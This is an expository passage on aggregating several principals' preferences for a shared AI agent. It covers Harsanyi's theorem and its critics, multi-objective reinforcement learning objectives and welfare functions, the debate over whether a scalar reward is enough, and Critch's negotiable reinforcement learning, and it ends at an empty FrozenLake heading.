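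Suppose person 1 wins. If the group now looks only at what remains to be decided, it will give all the money to person 2, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. But if it also counts the branch that didn't happen, keeping to the plan gives each person an average of 7, for a product of 49. Diverting the money whenever person 1 wins gives averages of 6 and 7.5, for a product of 45. The group therefore has good reason to keep its plan, and the endless tossing never starts. To reason this way, a shared agent must remember what could have happened, which an agent with a weighted sum can ignore.

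The philosopher John Broome defended the sum by describing the outcomes more fully, so that losing a fair draw counts as a different outcome from being passed over. If having had a fair chance is worth 0.1 to a patient who loses the toss, the toss totals 1.1 on average, or 1.05 if only patient 2 values it. The weighted sum now favours the toss without any change to the axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this reply, but they point out that it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether we can always do so without contradiction. Redescribing them is the easiest fix for a shared agent, since Critch and Russell's utility functions can depend on the whole sequence of states, which may include the draw. But it makes fairness depend on the principals' tastes, so the options tie again if neither patient cares about the procedure.

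Epstein and Segal would rather change the group's objective. They drop independence for the group and require instead that when the group is indifferent between two lotteries but some principals disagree about them, an even toss is better than either. They also require that a ⅓–⅔ mixture of two equally good lotteries be as good as a ⅔–⅓ mixture. With continuity and strong Pareto, this gives a quadratic function of the utilities. For two people who count equally, a simple one is

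W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂, with λ at least 0 and less than 1

At λ = 0.5, giving the kidney outright scores 0.5 and tossing a coin scores 0.75. As λ approaches 1, the ranking of options gets closer to that of the plain sum. But the formula requires more information than a weighted sum, because adding a constant to Bob's utilities can change which option has the highest W, though it never changes which has the highest weighted sum.

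One can also keep the sum and drop expected utility for the individuals. Bradley and Stefánsson consider theories in which a 50% chance of a kidney can be worth more than half the value of a kidney, so that the total is higher with the toss. They find that the best-known family of such theories needs rather contrived assumptions to favour the toss, and that their own theory, in which people value chances for their own sake, does better.

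*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) proposes averaging choices instead of utilities. The planner chooses at random, with probabilities that are a weighted average of the individuals' own choice probabilities. Each patient would choose the kidney for themselves, so with equal weights the planner tosses a fair coin, as Diamond wanted. The rule does badly with the cake, because Alice and Bob would each choose all of it. The planner would then toss a coin for the whole cake, although both would prefer the split to the toss.

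### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles. Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, and those utilities need not be on the same scale as well-being.

Suppose half a cake does Alice 12 units of good and a whole cake does her 30, and the same is true of Bob. Both are cautious, so their choices between gambles follow utilities of 20 for half a cake and 30 for a whole one. Giving one of them the whole cake does more total good than splitting it, 30 units against 24, but splitting it yields a higher total of the theorem's utilities, 40 against 30. Both scales rank more cake above less, and Sen saw nothing in Harsanyi's premises to show that the theorem's utilities measure well-being.

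Harsanyi replied that Sen would use these utilities to choose policies and yet refuse to call them welfare, which he described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks this reply misses Sen's point, but she defends Harsanyi on other grounds. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it means for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. Preferences between gambles offer a way to define this, and Harsanyi was entitled to adopt that definition and see whether utilitarianism followed. On her account, the dispute is mostly about the meaning of a word. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) considers a different defence, by Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark grants that they noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he doesn't think it closes the normative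 gap.

Greaves's defence depends on the claim that well-being has no independent scale. Anyone who thinks they can tell that the second half of a cake does Alice more good than the first, whatever gambles she would accept, will side with Sen. The owners of a shared robot can leave this question open if they only want a Pareto optimal policy, because Pareto optimality depends only on how each owner ranks gambles. They need an answer to Sen if they also want to claim that the robot does the most good.

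## Vector rewards and the choice of welfare function

A designer who uses a weighted sum has to fix the weights before the agent starts learning. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, or MORL, lets the principals postpone that decision. The agent receives a vector of rewards with one component for each principal, and learns the value of each policy to each principal. The principals can then compare the policies and choose one, using a weighted sum or some other rule. MORL assumes that the principals agree about how the environment works, so it uses a single transition function.

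### Values as vectors

In an ordinary MDP the value of a policy is one number. In a multi-objective MDP it is a vector:

V(π) = E[Σ_t γᵗ r_t] = (V₁(π), …, V_m(π))

Here V_j(π) is principal j's expected total reward under policy π. Unlike single numbers, two vectors of these values often cannot be ranked, because each may be better for a different principal. For example, the kitchen robot's three policies gave Alice and Bob long-run average rewards of (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), so switching between any two makes one owner worse off.

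The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto optimal policies. A convex coverage set contains, for every choice of weights, at least one policy that maximises the weighted sum, and it is usually much smaller than the front. The three kitchen policies form such a set, while the front also includes every random mixture on the edges between them.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives two reasons to compute a whole set of policies. The first is that the weights may change. A transport authority might weigh commuters' time against pollution using the price of pollution credits, which changes daily. It can compute the set once and look up the best policy for each day's price. The second is that nobody may be able to state the weights. A committee may disagree about a train line that would spoil a beautiful view, and its members may find it easier to choose from a list of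 specific plans than to put a number on the view. The owners of a shared robot often have the same difficulty.

### Finding the policies before the weights are known

There are infinitely many weightings, so no algorithm can try them all. A method called optimistic linear support gets by with a finite number. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes it as a loop around an ordinary learner that handles one reward at a time. Let Alice's weight be w and Bob's 1 − w. For the kitchen robot, the loop runs as follows:

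1. Solve the problem for w = 1 and w = 0. The learner finds "always sweep", at (1, 0), and "never sweep", at (0, 1).
2. Work out how good the known policies are at every other weight. "Always sweep" is worth w and "never sweep" is worth 1 − w. These two lines cross at w = 0.5, where both are worth 0.5. A crossing point like this, where the best known policy changes, is a corner weight.
3. Estimate how much an undiscovered policy could add there. Neither owner can average more than 1, so no policy is worth more than 1 at w = 0.5, and the possible gain is 0.5. When several corners are waiting, the algorithm takes the one with the largest possible gain.
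4. Solve the problem for w = 0.5. The learner finds "sweep only when dirty", which is worth 0.75. The algorithm adds this policy, deletes the old corner and computes the new ones, at w = 0.25 and w = 0.75.
5. Solve the problem at both new corners. The best value is 0.75 each time, which the known policies already reach. No corners are left, and the algorithm stops.

Five runs of an ordinary learner have produced the full coverage set. The final corners are where one owner's weight is three times the other's, and we already saw that the best policy changes at those points.

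It is enough to check the corners. The best achievable value at each w is the highest of many straight lines, so its graph is convex. Between two neighbouring corners, the best *known* value is a single straight line, so the gap between the two values is also convex, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. Therefore, if no policy improves on the known ones at the corners, none does at any other w. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this theorem to decide which weights to train on next.

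A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies and so finitely many corners. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) uses this to prove that a related method always finishes with a complete set. The proof requires a learner that finds the best policy for every weighting it receives. Neural networks don't guarantee this, and the 2016 paper acknowledges that deep learning gives no bound on the error.

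The weights can also be read as probabilities. The survey describes a 1980 result by White and Kim, who turned a multi-objective MDP into a POMDP in which only one of the objectives is the true one and the agent doesn't know which. The agent's probability that Alice's reward is the true one then has exactly the same role as her weight. This probability never changes, because the agent's observations give it no evidence about which objective is true.

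### Three places to apply a welfare function

Suppose Alice and Bob want the robot to maximise the smaller of their two utilities. They still have to decide which quantities to compare. Let G be the vector of total rewards from one run and u the welfare function. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish three objectives:

- Scalarised expected returns, or SER: u(E[G]). Average over runs first, then apply the welfare function.
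- Expected scalarised returns, or ESR: E[u(G)]. Apply the welfare function to each complete run, then average.
- Returns of scalarised rewards: E[Σ_t γᵗ u(r_t)]. Apply the welfare function at every step, then add up.

All three give the same result for a weighted sum but can disagree for other rules. For example, suppose policy A gives Alice and Bob (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance, and policy B gives them (4, 4) for certain.

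| | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, SER | min(5, 5) = 5 | 4 | A |
| Minimum, ESR | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | 4 | B |
| Weighted sum, any weights | 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5 | 4 | A |

The per-step version also depends on timing. If B rewards both owners in the same hour, that hour's minimum is 4. If it rewards Alice in the first hour and Bob in the second, the minimum is 0 in both hours and B scores 0, although each owner still ends up with 4.

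The appropriate objective depends on how often the policy runs and when the harm or benefit occurs. If the robot repeats A every day for a year, both owners will average about 5 a day, and B would leave both worse off. If it acts only once, A is certain to leave one of them with nothing. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, give the example of a power plant with a pollution limit. Low-pollution days can offset high-pollution days if the limit applies to the year's total, but not if the city fines the plant for every day over the limit. A per-step rule suits cases like Mertens and colleagues' example of car collisions, because many light bumps do less damage than one hard impact.

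### Maximin, Nash, Gini and power means

The minimum is one of several welfare functions in common use. For positive utilities u₁, …, u_m, the main ones are:

- The maximin rule maximises the lowest utility.
- The Nash product multiplies the utilities together. Nash proposed it for bargaining, with each utility measured from what the party would get without a deal.
- The generalised Gini function sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum in which lower utilities get larger weights.
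- The power mean is ((u₁ᵖ + … + u_mᵖ)/m)^(1/p). At p = 1 it is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies as the Nash product does, and as p falls towards −∞ it becomes the minimum.

Suppose three policies give Alice and Bob utilities of (16, 1), (9, 4) and (5, 5). The highest score in each row is in bold.

| | (16, 1) | (9, 4) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
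| Average (p = 1) | **8.5** | 6.5 | 5 |
| Gini, weights 0.75 and 0.25 | 4.75 | **5.25** | 5 |
| Nash product | 16 | **36** | 25 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 1.9 | **5.5** | 5 |
| Maximin | 1 | 4 | **5** |

The Gini function selects (16, 1) when the weight on the worse-off owner is below 0.7, (9, 4) when it is between 0.7 and 0.8, and (5, 5) when it is above 0.8. The function assigns weights by rank, so swapping Alice's and Bob's utilities doesn't change the score.

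These rules don't remove the problem of scale that weighted sums have. If we multiply Bob's utilities by ten, the lowest utilities under the three policies become 10, 9 and 5, and the maximin rule switches from (5, 5) to the policy that was worst for Bob. The same policy still has the highest Nash product, because every product grows tenfold. But the Nash product depends on where zero lies, so adding 10 to all of Bob's utilities gives the first policy the highest product.

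### Which of Harsanyi's premises gives way

Any rule other than a weighted sum has to break one of Harsanyi's premises, and where we apply the welfare function determines which.

Under SER, the group's preferences depend only on the principals' expected utilities, so the group is indifferent whenever all the principals are, as Pareto indifference requires. But SER violates the independence axiom. Under the maximin rule, a certain (1, 1) scores 1 and beats a certain (10, 0), which scores 0. If each is mixed with an equal chance of (0, 10), the expected utilities become (0.5, 5.5) and (5, 5), which score 0.5 and 5, so the ranking reverses. For the same reason, the maximin rule under SER favours the coin toss in Diamond's kidney case.

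Under ESR, the group assigns a number to each outcome and maximises that number's expected value, so it satisfies independence but violates Pareto indifference. For example, a fair toss between (8, 0) and (0, 8) has an expected value of 4 for each owner, the same as policy B, but the maximin rule scores the toss at 0 and B at 4. The earlier choice of B over A is a more serious failure, because both owners expect more from A. The per-step rule also satisfies independence but violates Pareto indifference, since it can rank one timetable above another when every owner's total is the same.

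This objection to ESR applies only if the rewards are the owners' utilities. If they are instead amounts of money, and each owner's utility is the square root of the amount, then A is worth about 1.6 to each owner and B is worth 2. Both owners prefer B, and any weighted sum of their utilities also ranks B higher. Before adopting an ESR rule out of a dislike of unequal outcomes, a designer should therefore check whether the rewards already account for the principals' own dislike of risk.

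### Why the agent may need memory or a coin

Standard learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's value into the reward so far and the best that can still follow. Hayes and colleagues point out that this split fails under ESR when the welfare function is nonlinear. For example, if welfare is the minimum of the rewards, (4, 0) and (0, 4) each have welfare 0, but their sum, (4, 4), has welfare 4. The robot's best next action can therefore depend on who has already received what.

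Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give a two-step example. At the first step, the agent receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. At the second, it chooses which principal gets 4. An agent that remembers the first reward gives the second to the other principal and always scores 4. An agent that sees only the present state chooses the wrong principal half the time and averages 2. The usual remedy is to add the running total of rewards to the state.

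With this remedy, an agent needs rewards for as long as it acts, even with a fixed policy, because it must keep its running total up to date. An ordinary agent needs them only while it is learning. Vamplew and Foale were the first to report this difference. A household robot, for example, might have to keep measuring how well it has served each owner, perhaps with sensors that were available only in the laboratory.

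A learned model of the rewards can replace the sensors, but this may change which policy is best. In the example, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), which doesn't tell the agent which principal is behind. Vamplew and Foale add a safer option at the first step that leads to (3, 3) for certain. An agent that can see its rewards should ignore this option and score 4, while one that can't should take it and score 3 instead of 2. Vamplew and Foale recommend training with the reward model from the start if the real rewards will be missing later.

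Under SER, the agent may need to randomise. If it must choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10), either choice scores 0 under the maximin rule, while a fair coin toss scores 5. Randomising is never necessary in a single-reward MDP, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. In long tasks, the agent can favour each principal in turn instead of tossing a coin. The survey describes a machine with three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action gives each principal 10. Alternating between the other two gives 15.8 and 14.2, and tossing a coin once and then repeating one of them gives each an expected 15. But alternating requires the agent to remember whose turn it is, and a coin toss may be unacceptable in some settings, such as choosing a patient's treatment.

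The convex coverage set leaves out the third action because no weighting selects it. If the agent may randomise, this loses nothing under SER, because mixtures of the policies in the set reach the rest of the Pareto front. The survey concludes that designers need the full Pareto front only when they require deterministic policies and the welfare function is nonlinear.

That conclusion doesn't hold under ESR. Policy B is not in the coverage set, and no mixture of other policies gives (4, 4) *for certain*. Hayes and colleagues therefore have the agent learn each policy's full distribution of returns, and discard a policy only if another has a better distribution.

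### When nobody has settled on a rule

Principals who cannot agree on weights may not agree on a welfare function either. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for finding a short list of policies that includes a good one for every power mean from the minimum to the average. The algorithm starts with a very low exponent p and finds the best policy for it. It then searches for a higher p at which that policy still scores at least a chosen fraction of the best possible, say 90 per cent, and finds the best policy for the new p. It repeats this until it reaches p = 1, the average. The upper bound on the list's length grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards and doesn't depend on the number of principals.

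They tested the method on a simulated taxi with four routes, on aid for twelve groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and on data from an Indian maternal health programme that must choose which mothers health workers call. They scored each list by the fraction of the best achievable welfare it reached at the worst value of p.

| | Policies in the list | Kim and colleagues' method | Best policies for random values of p | Random policies |
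|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 2 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.568 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Health calls | 3 | 0.982 | 0.929 | 0.589 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The lists never needed more than ten policies. Finding them took many more optimisations, for example 43 for the four disaster policies, though a version that needed less computation reached 0.921 with four. The taxi results were less regular, and a list of eight policies scored only 0.87, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in learning. In all three tests the algorithm chose from a fixed stock of policies trained in advance, so the figures measure how well a few policies can represent that stock. The principals still have to pick one policy from the list.

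In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) trained a single network to produce a policy for any set of Gini weights. One version uses only the present state, another also uses the rewards so far, and the third adds randomised actions. To show why past rewards matter, they describe an agent that has already earned (10, 0) and can now add (0, 10) or (5, 5). The weights are 0.8 on the smaller reward and 0.2 on the larger. If the agent counts only future rewards, the second option is better, scoring 5 against 2. If it also counts past rewards, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), and the first option is better, scoring 10 against 7.

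They compared these versions with three existing MORL methods on three tasks, using five random seeds each: balancing populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting three kinds of resource on a grid, and advertising seven products. Their methods had the highest Gini scores in all three tasks, which is partly to be expected because the other methods were not designed to maximise the Gini function. The hypervolume of each method's trade-offs is a more independent check. On this measure, the version with memory and randomisation led clearly on the grid, at 24.4 against 17.5 for the best rival. It led only slightly with the otters, at 2.91 against 2.82. Its lead in advertising, 10.62 against 10.55, was far smaller than the variation between runs.

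Siddique and colleagues also state that a coverage set always contains a policy that maximises the Gini function. This is true only if the set includes mixtures. In the three-action example, suppose the agent must repeat one action forever and the Gini function gives the worse-off principal a weight of 0.75. The best action is then the one that yields (1, 1), but the deterministic coverage set does not contain the policy of repeating it.

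Mertens and colleagues question whether designers can settle on one of SER, ESR and the per-step rule. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three jobs with toxic substances each day for a month. A large dose in one day is dangerous, and so is a large total over one or many months. Their measure of safety falls steeply around doses of 25 a day and 400 a month. They trained one agent for each objective and a fourth for the product of all three, with three seeds each.

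The per-step agent kept each worker on the job that matched their skill. The ESR agent rotated the workers so that everyone's monthly total stayed near 400, but this put some days over the daily limit. The SER agent protected the two most skilled workers but not the third. The agent with the combined objective put the least skilled worker on the most toxic job even more often.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection, and that the separate objectives could have hidden this. A hand calculation supports the need for a change. Only the most skilled worker can do the most toxic job within the daily limit, at an average dose of 17.5. Over thirty days that adds up to 525, so no timetable can meet both limits for everyone. It is sound to consider several timescales at once, but the timescales alone do not explain why the agent sacrificed a worker.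 Each objective adds up the three workers' safety scores, and the score of a worker already far over the limit can fall little further, so the agent has an incentive to keep exposing that worker. A maximin rule across the workers would remove this incentive.

### Is a single reward enough?

An older dispute about whether agents need vector rewards at all underlies these methods. Richard Sutton had proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single-number reward. In 2021 he, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup argued that maximising such a reward could account for intelligence itself. McGill University's lecture slides on their paper, *Reward is Enough*, reproduce the example of a robot rewarded only for a clean kitchen. To do well, it would need to see, remember, handle utensils and even persuade children to make less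 mess. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that agents can have several objectives, but held that one number can represent a weighted combination of them.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a weighted combination cannot represent every way of trading off objectives. No weighting selects policies in a concave part of the Pareto front, and no single number can express a strict order of priority in which any gain in safety outweighs every gain in speed. They added that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when people's priorities change, and can explain which trade-off it made. They also thought single rewards dangerous. They compared an agent that Silver and colleagues had imagined, which develops general intelligence in order to collect round pebbles, to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine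 consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

The safety argument for vector rewards is limited, because once the principals choose a welfare function, the agent maximises a single number and may do so just as ruthlessly as an agent with a scalar reward. The advantage is that people can see the components of the reward and change how the agent combines them. Vamplew and colleagues propose regular review and adjustment, but concede that this might not keep a superhuman system under control.

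Later work answered much of the mathematical question. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward based only on the present state and action. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) then worked out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) lists these five conditions as completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and a condition on how preferences treat delay. The first four are the expected-utility axioms that Harsanyi imposed on the group.

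This shows which welfare functions a single reward can express. Both sides accept that a weighted sum with fixed weights and a common discount factor is ordinary reinforcement learning. So is a per-step rule, because its value at each step is already a single number. An ESR rule can also be expressed as a single reward if the agent remembers its running totals and receives u(G) at the end of the run. A non-linear SER rule cannot, because it violates independence and may require a coin toss that no single reward would make strictly best. Vamplew and colleagues were right about this, though a concave region of the Pareto front matters less than they implied for principals who use SER and allow mixtures.

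The remaining disagreement is about whether goals ought to satisfy the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a reward rules out goals that cannot be compared. Hamidi and Deacon add goals with limits like those animals face, such as gathering food while keeping average risk within a budget. Foraging all the time may exceed the budget when foraging half the time does not, so mixing in a safe option can make an unacceptable plan acceptable, which violates the independence axiom. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) still uses Bowling and colleagues' theorem to link rewards and preferences, and treats what a reward can express as only one of several questions about goals.

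In practice the two camps have moved closer together. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes Silver and Sutton's more recent proposal, in which an agent builds its reward from many measurements, such as a user's vital signs, and adjusts how it combines them as the user responds. The agent still maximises one number, but the components stay separate and people can influence the weights.

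A reward that compresses priorities into one number is still easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and scores them on nine yes-or-no criteria, five of which are meant to take priority. If an idea meets at least four of the five, its reward is the number of priority criteria it meets; otherwise, it is the number it meets out of all nine. An idea that meets every criterion therefore earns 5, while one that fails two priority criteria and meets the rest earns 7.

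## Differing beliefs: why the weights must shift

Multi-objective reinforcement learning assumes that the principals agree about how the world works. Critch dropped that assumption in 2017. Critch and Russell restated his result later that year, and in 2018 Desai and colleagues tested it on a small problem under the name negotiable reinforcement learning (NRL). NRL's main theorem describes every ex ante Pareto optimal policy for principals with different priors. Under such a policy, each observation raises or lowers the weight on a principal's utility, depending on how probable that principal's prior made the observation.

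### What a robot with fixed weights does

Alice and Bob each expect 27 from betting on the cake's colour, where Alice gets the cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, and 20 from splitting it evenly.

Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum, with weight r on Alice's utility and 1 − r on Bob's. Neither owner cares about the colour, so the three ways of cutting the cake score the same whatever the robot sees:

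- all to Alice: 30r
- split: 20
- all to Bob: 30(1 − r)

In Critch and Russell's analysis, the robot gives Bob the whole cake when r is below 1/3, splits it when r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake when r is above 2/3. The colour makes no difference in any of these ranges.

When two options tie, the robot could use the colour to choose between them. At r = 2/3, giving Alice everything and splitting the cake both score 20. The robot might then give Alice the whole of a red cake and split a green one. This yields (29, 18), which is Pareto optimal, but Bob expects 9 less than he would from the bet on the colour. At r = 1/3, breaking the tie by colour in the same way yields (18, 29), so even with this method no value of r gives both owners 27.

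The colour matters only because the owners made different predictions about it. Critch and Russell compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The bettors may never need the answer for anything else, but whoever holds the money has to find it out. A robot with fixed weights cannot settle such a bet, because its objective ignores who predicted what.

### What the theorem assumes

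NRL makes four main assumptions about the agreement between the principals:

- The policy has full memory, so each action can depend on everything the agent has observed and done.
- The principals have common knowledge of the policy and of one another's priors. Everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on.
- The agent can mix policies freely by drawing a random number at the start.
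- The principals do not act after the launch. They choose a policy together, and from then on they only live with its results.

Mixing policies freely adds little once the agent remembers its full history. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that for any two history-dependent policies, a third history-dependent policy achieves a chosen mixture of their expected returns in several models at once.

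Common knowledge of the priors is harder to accept. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior cannot have common knowledge that they disagree. NRL therefore needs principals whose priors differed from the outset. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch defended this as realistic, because people differ in their genes, culture and education. But he doubted that people often have common knowledge of a disagreement. Two people might argue over whether losing privacy to AI systems would distress anyone, without noticing that only one of them counts sweating and racing thoughts as distress. In his experience, when people keep discussing a lasting disagreement, they always find some confusion or difference in information behind it.

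If Critch is right, his theorem rarely applies exactly. The owners' bet might rest on a misunderstanding that more conversation would have cleared up. Critch suggests that Alice could give up some of her weight in exchange for information that only Bob has, but he leaves open how much she should give up.

NRL also treats the principals as ideal Bayesians, who change their beliefs only when they observe something. Real people also change their minds by thinking longer, and Critch told Filan that ignoring this was a major shortcoming of the framework. Another simplification is the sharp line between the machine and its environment, which does not hold if somebody can copy or simulate the machine.

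### Deriving the shifting weights

The derivation starts from the Polytope Lemma. With free mixing, the attainable set is convex, and a Pareto optimal policy maximises

w_A EU_A(π) + w_B EU_B(π)

for some weights that are zero or more and add up to 1. The lemma doesn't require shared beliefs, because each owner's expected utility comes from that owner's own prior.

These weights can be fixed because they multiply expectations formed before anyone has seen the cake. The robot in the cake example failed because it applied fixed weights to expectations formed afterwards. We still have to work out which weights an agent should use once the cake has been seen.

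Critch builds a single POMDP out of Alice's and Bob's. In it, a coin that the agent never sees comes up "Alice" with probability w_A and "Bob" with probability w_B. If it comes up "Alice", the world follows Alice's model and the agent's utility is U_A; if "Bob", the world follows Bob's model and the utility is U_B. Formally, each state is a pair (j, s), where j records the coin toss and never changes, and s is a state in principal j's model.

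Averaging over the two results of the toss, a policy's expected utility in this mixture POMDP is w_A EU_A(π) + w_B EU_B(π), exactly the sum that a Pareto optimal policy maximises. So the problem of serving two principals with different beliefs has become the problem of finding an optimal policy for one POMDP. (Both 2017 papers also multiply the observation probabilities by the weight of the principal concerned. This must be a slip, since the probabilities would no longer add up to 1.)

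White and Kim's hidden "true objective" in multi-objective MDPs is the special case in which the world works the same way however the coin lands. When Alice's and Bob's models differ, the observations provide evidence about how the coin landed.

We can now apply Bayes' rule. For a history h with observations o₁, …, o_i and actions a₁, …, a_{i−1}, let

L_j(h) = P_j(o₁, …, o_i | do(a₁, …, a_{i−1}))

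This is the probability that principal j's prior gives to the observations when the agent takes those actions. The "do" indicates that the actions themselves don't count as evidence. The agent follows the same policy whichever way the coin fell, so its own choices reveal nothing about the toss. After the history h, the probability that the coin came up "Alice" is

w_A(h) = w_A L_A(h) / (w_A L_A(h) + w_B L_B(h))

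The last step uses Bellman's principle of optimality. An optimal policy for a single POMDP chooses, after every history, the action with the highest expected utility, given that it will also choose optimally later. Splitting that expectation according to the coin gives the theorem. After each history h, a Pareto optimal policy picks an action a that maximises

w_A L_A(h) · E_A[U_A | h, a] + w_B L_B(h) · E_B[U_B | h, a]

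The designer solves this by working backwards from the last time step. The same formula holds for any number of principals, with one term for each, and the utilities do not have to be sums of rewards. Critch told Filan that the proof was just linear algebra and that the only special thing about it was bothering to think about it.

Each observation multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that observation. In the kitchen, Alice thought the floor had a 50 per cent chance of being dirty, Bob thought 20 per cent, and both expected the camera to be right four times out of five. Alice therefore gave a picture of dirt a probability of 0.5, and Bob gave it 0.32. If their weights were equal before the picture, Alice's becomes 0.61 and Bob's 0.39.

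The agent then evaluates each action for Alice as though the floor were dirty with probability 0.8, and for Bob as though the probability were 0.5. It has no belief of its own about the floor. The theorem's other difference from an ordinary weighted sum is that the agent judges what is good for each principal by that principal's beliefs, updated on what the agent has seen.

If the principals have the same beliefs, L_A(h) and L_B(h) are equal after every history, so this common factor cancels and the weights keep their starting values. The agent then maximises Harsanyi's weighted sum. The weights also do not change when the principals give the next observation the same probability, however much they disagree about other things.

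In one of Critch's two interpretations of the formula, the agent settles a small bet between the principals at every step, moving weight from the worse predictor to the better one, much as a betting market moves money. A Pareto optimal policy leaves no further bet that both principals would want to make.

The other reading treats the hidden coin as real, so that it determines whether Alice or Bob has both the true model and the right utility function to maximise. Critch calls the coin a fiction, because a good weather forecaster need not have good values. But he speculates that people who feel they are discovering moral truths by observing the world may be doing something similar, if they are torn between several outlooks that each combine factual beliefs with values.

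### The cake with other weights and beliefs

With equal starting weights, a red cake moves Alice's weight to 0.9 and Bob's to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Bob. A green cake has the opposite effect, so the robot carries out the bet on the colour.

Other starting weights select other corners of the attainable set:

| Alice's starting weight | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Expected utilities |
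|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | All to Bob | All to Bob | (0, 30) |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Split | All to Bob | (18, 29) |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | All to Alice | All to Bob | (27, 27) |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | All to Alice | Split | (29, 18) |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | (30, 0) |

The robot gives Bob the whole cake when his weight is more than twice Alice's, gives it to Alice when hers is more than twice his, and otherwise splits it evenly. A green cake cuts the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's to a ninth of its starting value. She therefore needs a starting ratio of 9 to 2, a weight of 9/11, to get half of a green cake, and a ratio of 18 to 1, a weight of 18/19, to get all of it. The bet on the colour is the best policy over a wide range of starting weights, even when Alice starts with four times Bob's weight.

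Differing beliefs lead to a bet only when the owners are confident enough. Suppose Alice believes the cake will be red with probability c, Bob believes with the same probability that it will be green, and their starting weights are equal. After a red cake Alice's weight is c, so giving her the whole cake scores 30c, against 20 for splitting it. The bet is therefore better only when c is above two thirds. At 60 per cent confidence the weights still move, to 0.6 and 0.4, but the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. More cautious owners need more confidence. If half a cake were worth 28 to each of them, the threshold would be about 93 per cent, and Alice and Bob's 90 per cent confidence would not be enough.

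When only one owner has a firm opinion, equal weights can leave that owner worse off than an even split would. Suppose Alice is still 90 per cent sure of red but Bob thinks red and green equally likely. A red cake raises Alice's weight to only 0.64, so the robot splits the cake. A green cake raises Bob's weight to 0.83, so he gets all of it. The policy is Pareto optimal, but Bob expects 25 from it while Alice expects 18, less than she would get if the robot always split the cake.

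To give Alice at least 20, the owners can raise her starting weight to 10/19. When the cake is red, the robot is then indifferent between splitting it and giving it all to her. If it gives her all of a red cake with probability 2/9 and otherwise splits it, Alice expects 20 and Bob expects 22.8. Every policy on that edge of the attainable set scores the same under these weights, so the owners must also specify the probability of 2/9. Critch lists how to choose a particular point on an edge as an open problem. He suggests altering the utility functions very slightly, so that the boundary curves and each point on it has its own weights.

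### Zero weights and events thought impossible

Critch and Russell use the strong condition for Pareto optimality, while Desai and colleagues use the weak one, as Critch did in his first paper.

They all state the theorem with starting weights of zero or more, which is correct for the weak condition. To guarantee the strong condition, the starting weights must all be positive, as in a fixed weighted sum.

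A positive weight can later fall to zero. Suppose Alice is certain that the cake is red, and it turns out to be green. Her prior gave this observation a probability of 0, so her weight becomes 0, and no later observation can restore it. If there is a second cake that Alice would love but Bob hates, the robot may now throw it away. The policy meets even the strong condition, because Alice thought a green cake was impossible and so expected to lose nothing under the rule.

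If the cake is blue, and both owners had ruled that out, the theorem allows the robot to do anything. To avoid such cases, a designer could require each prior to give at least a small probability to everything the agent might observe.

### The FrozenLake experiment

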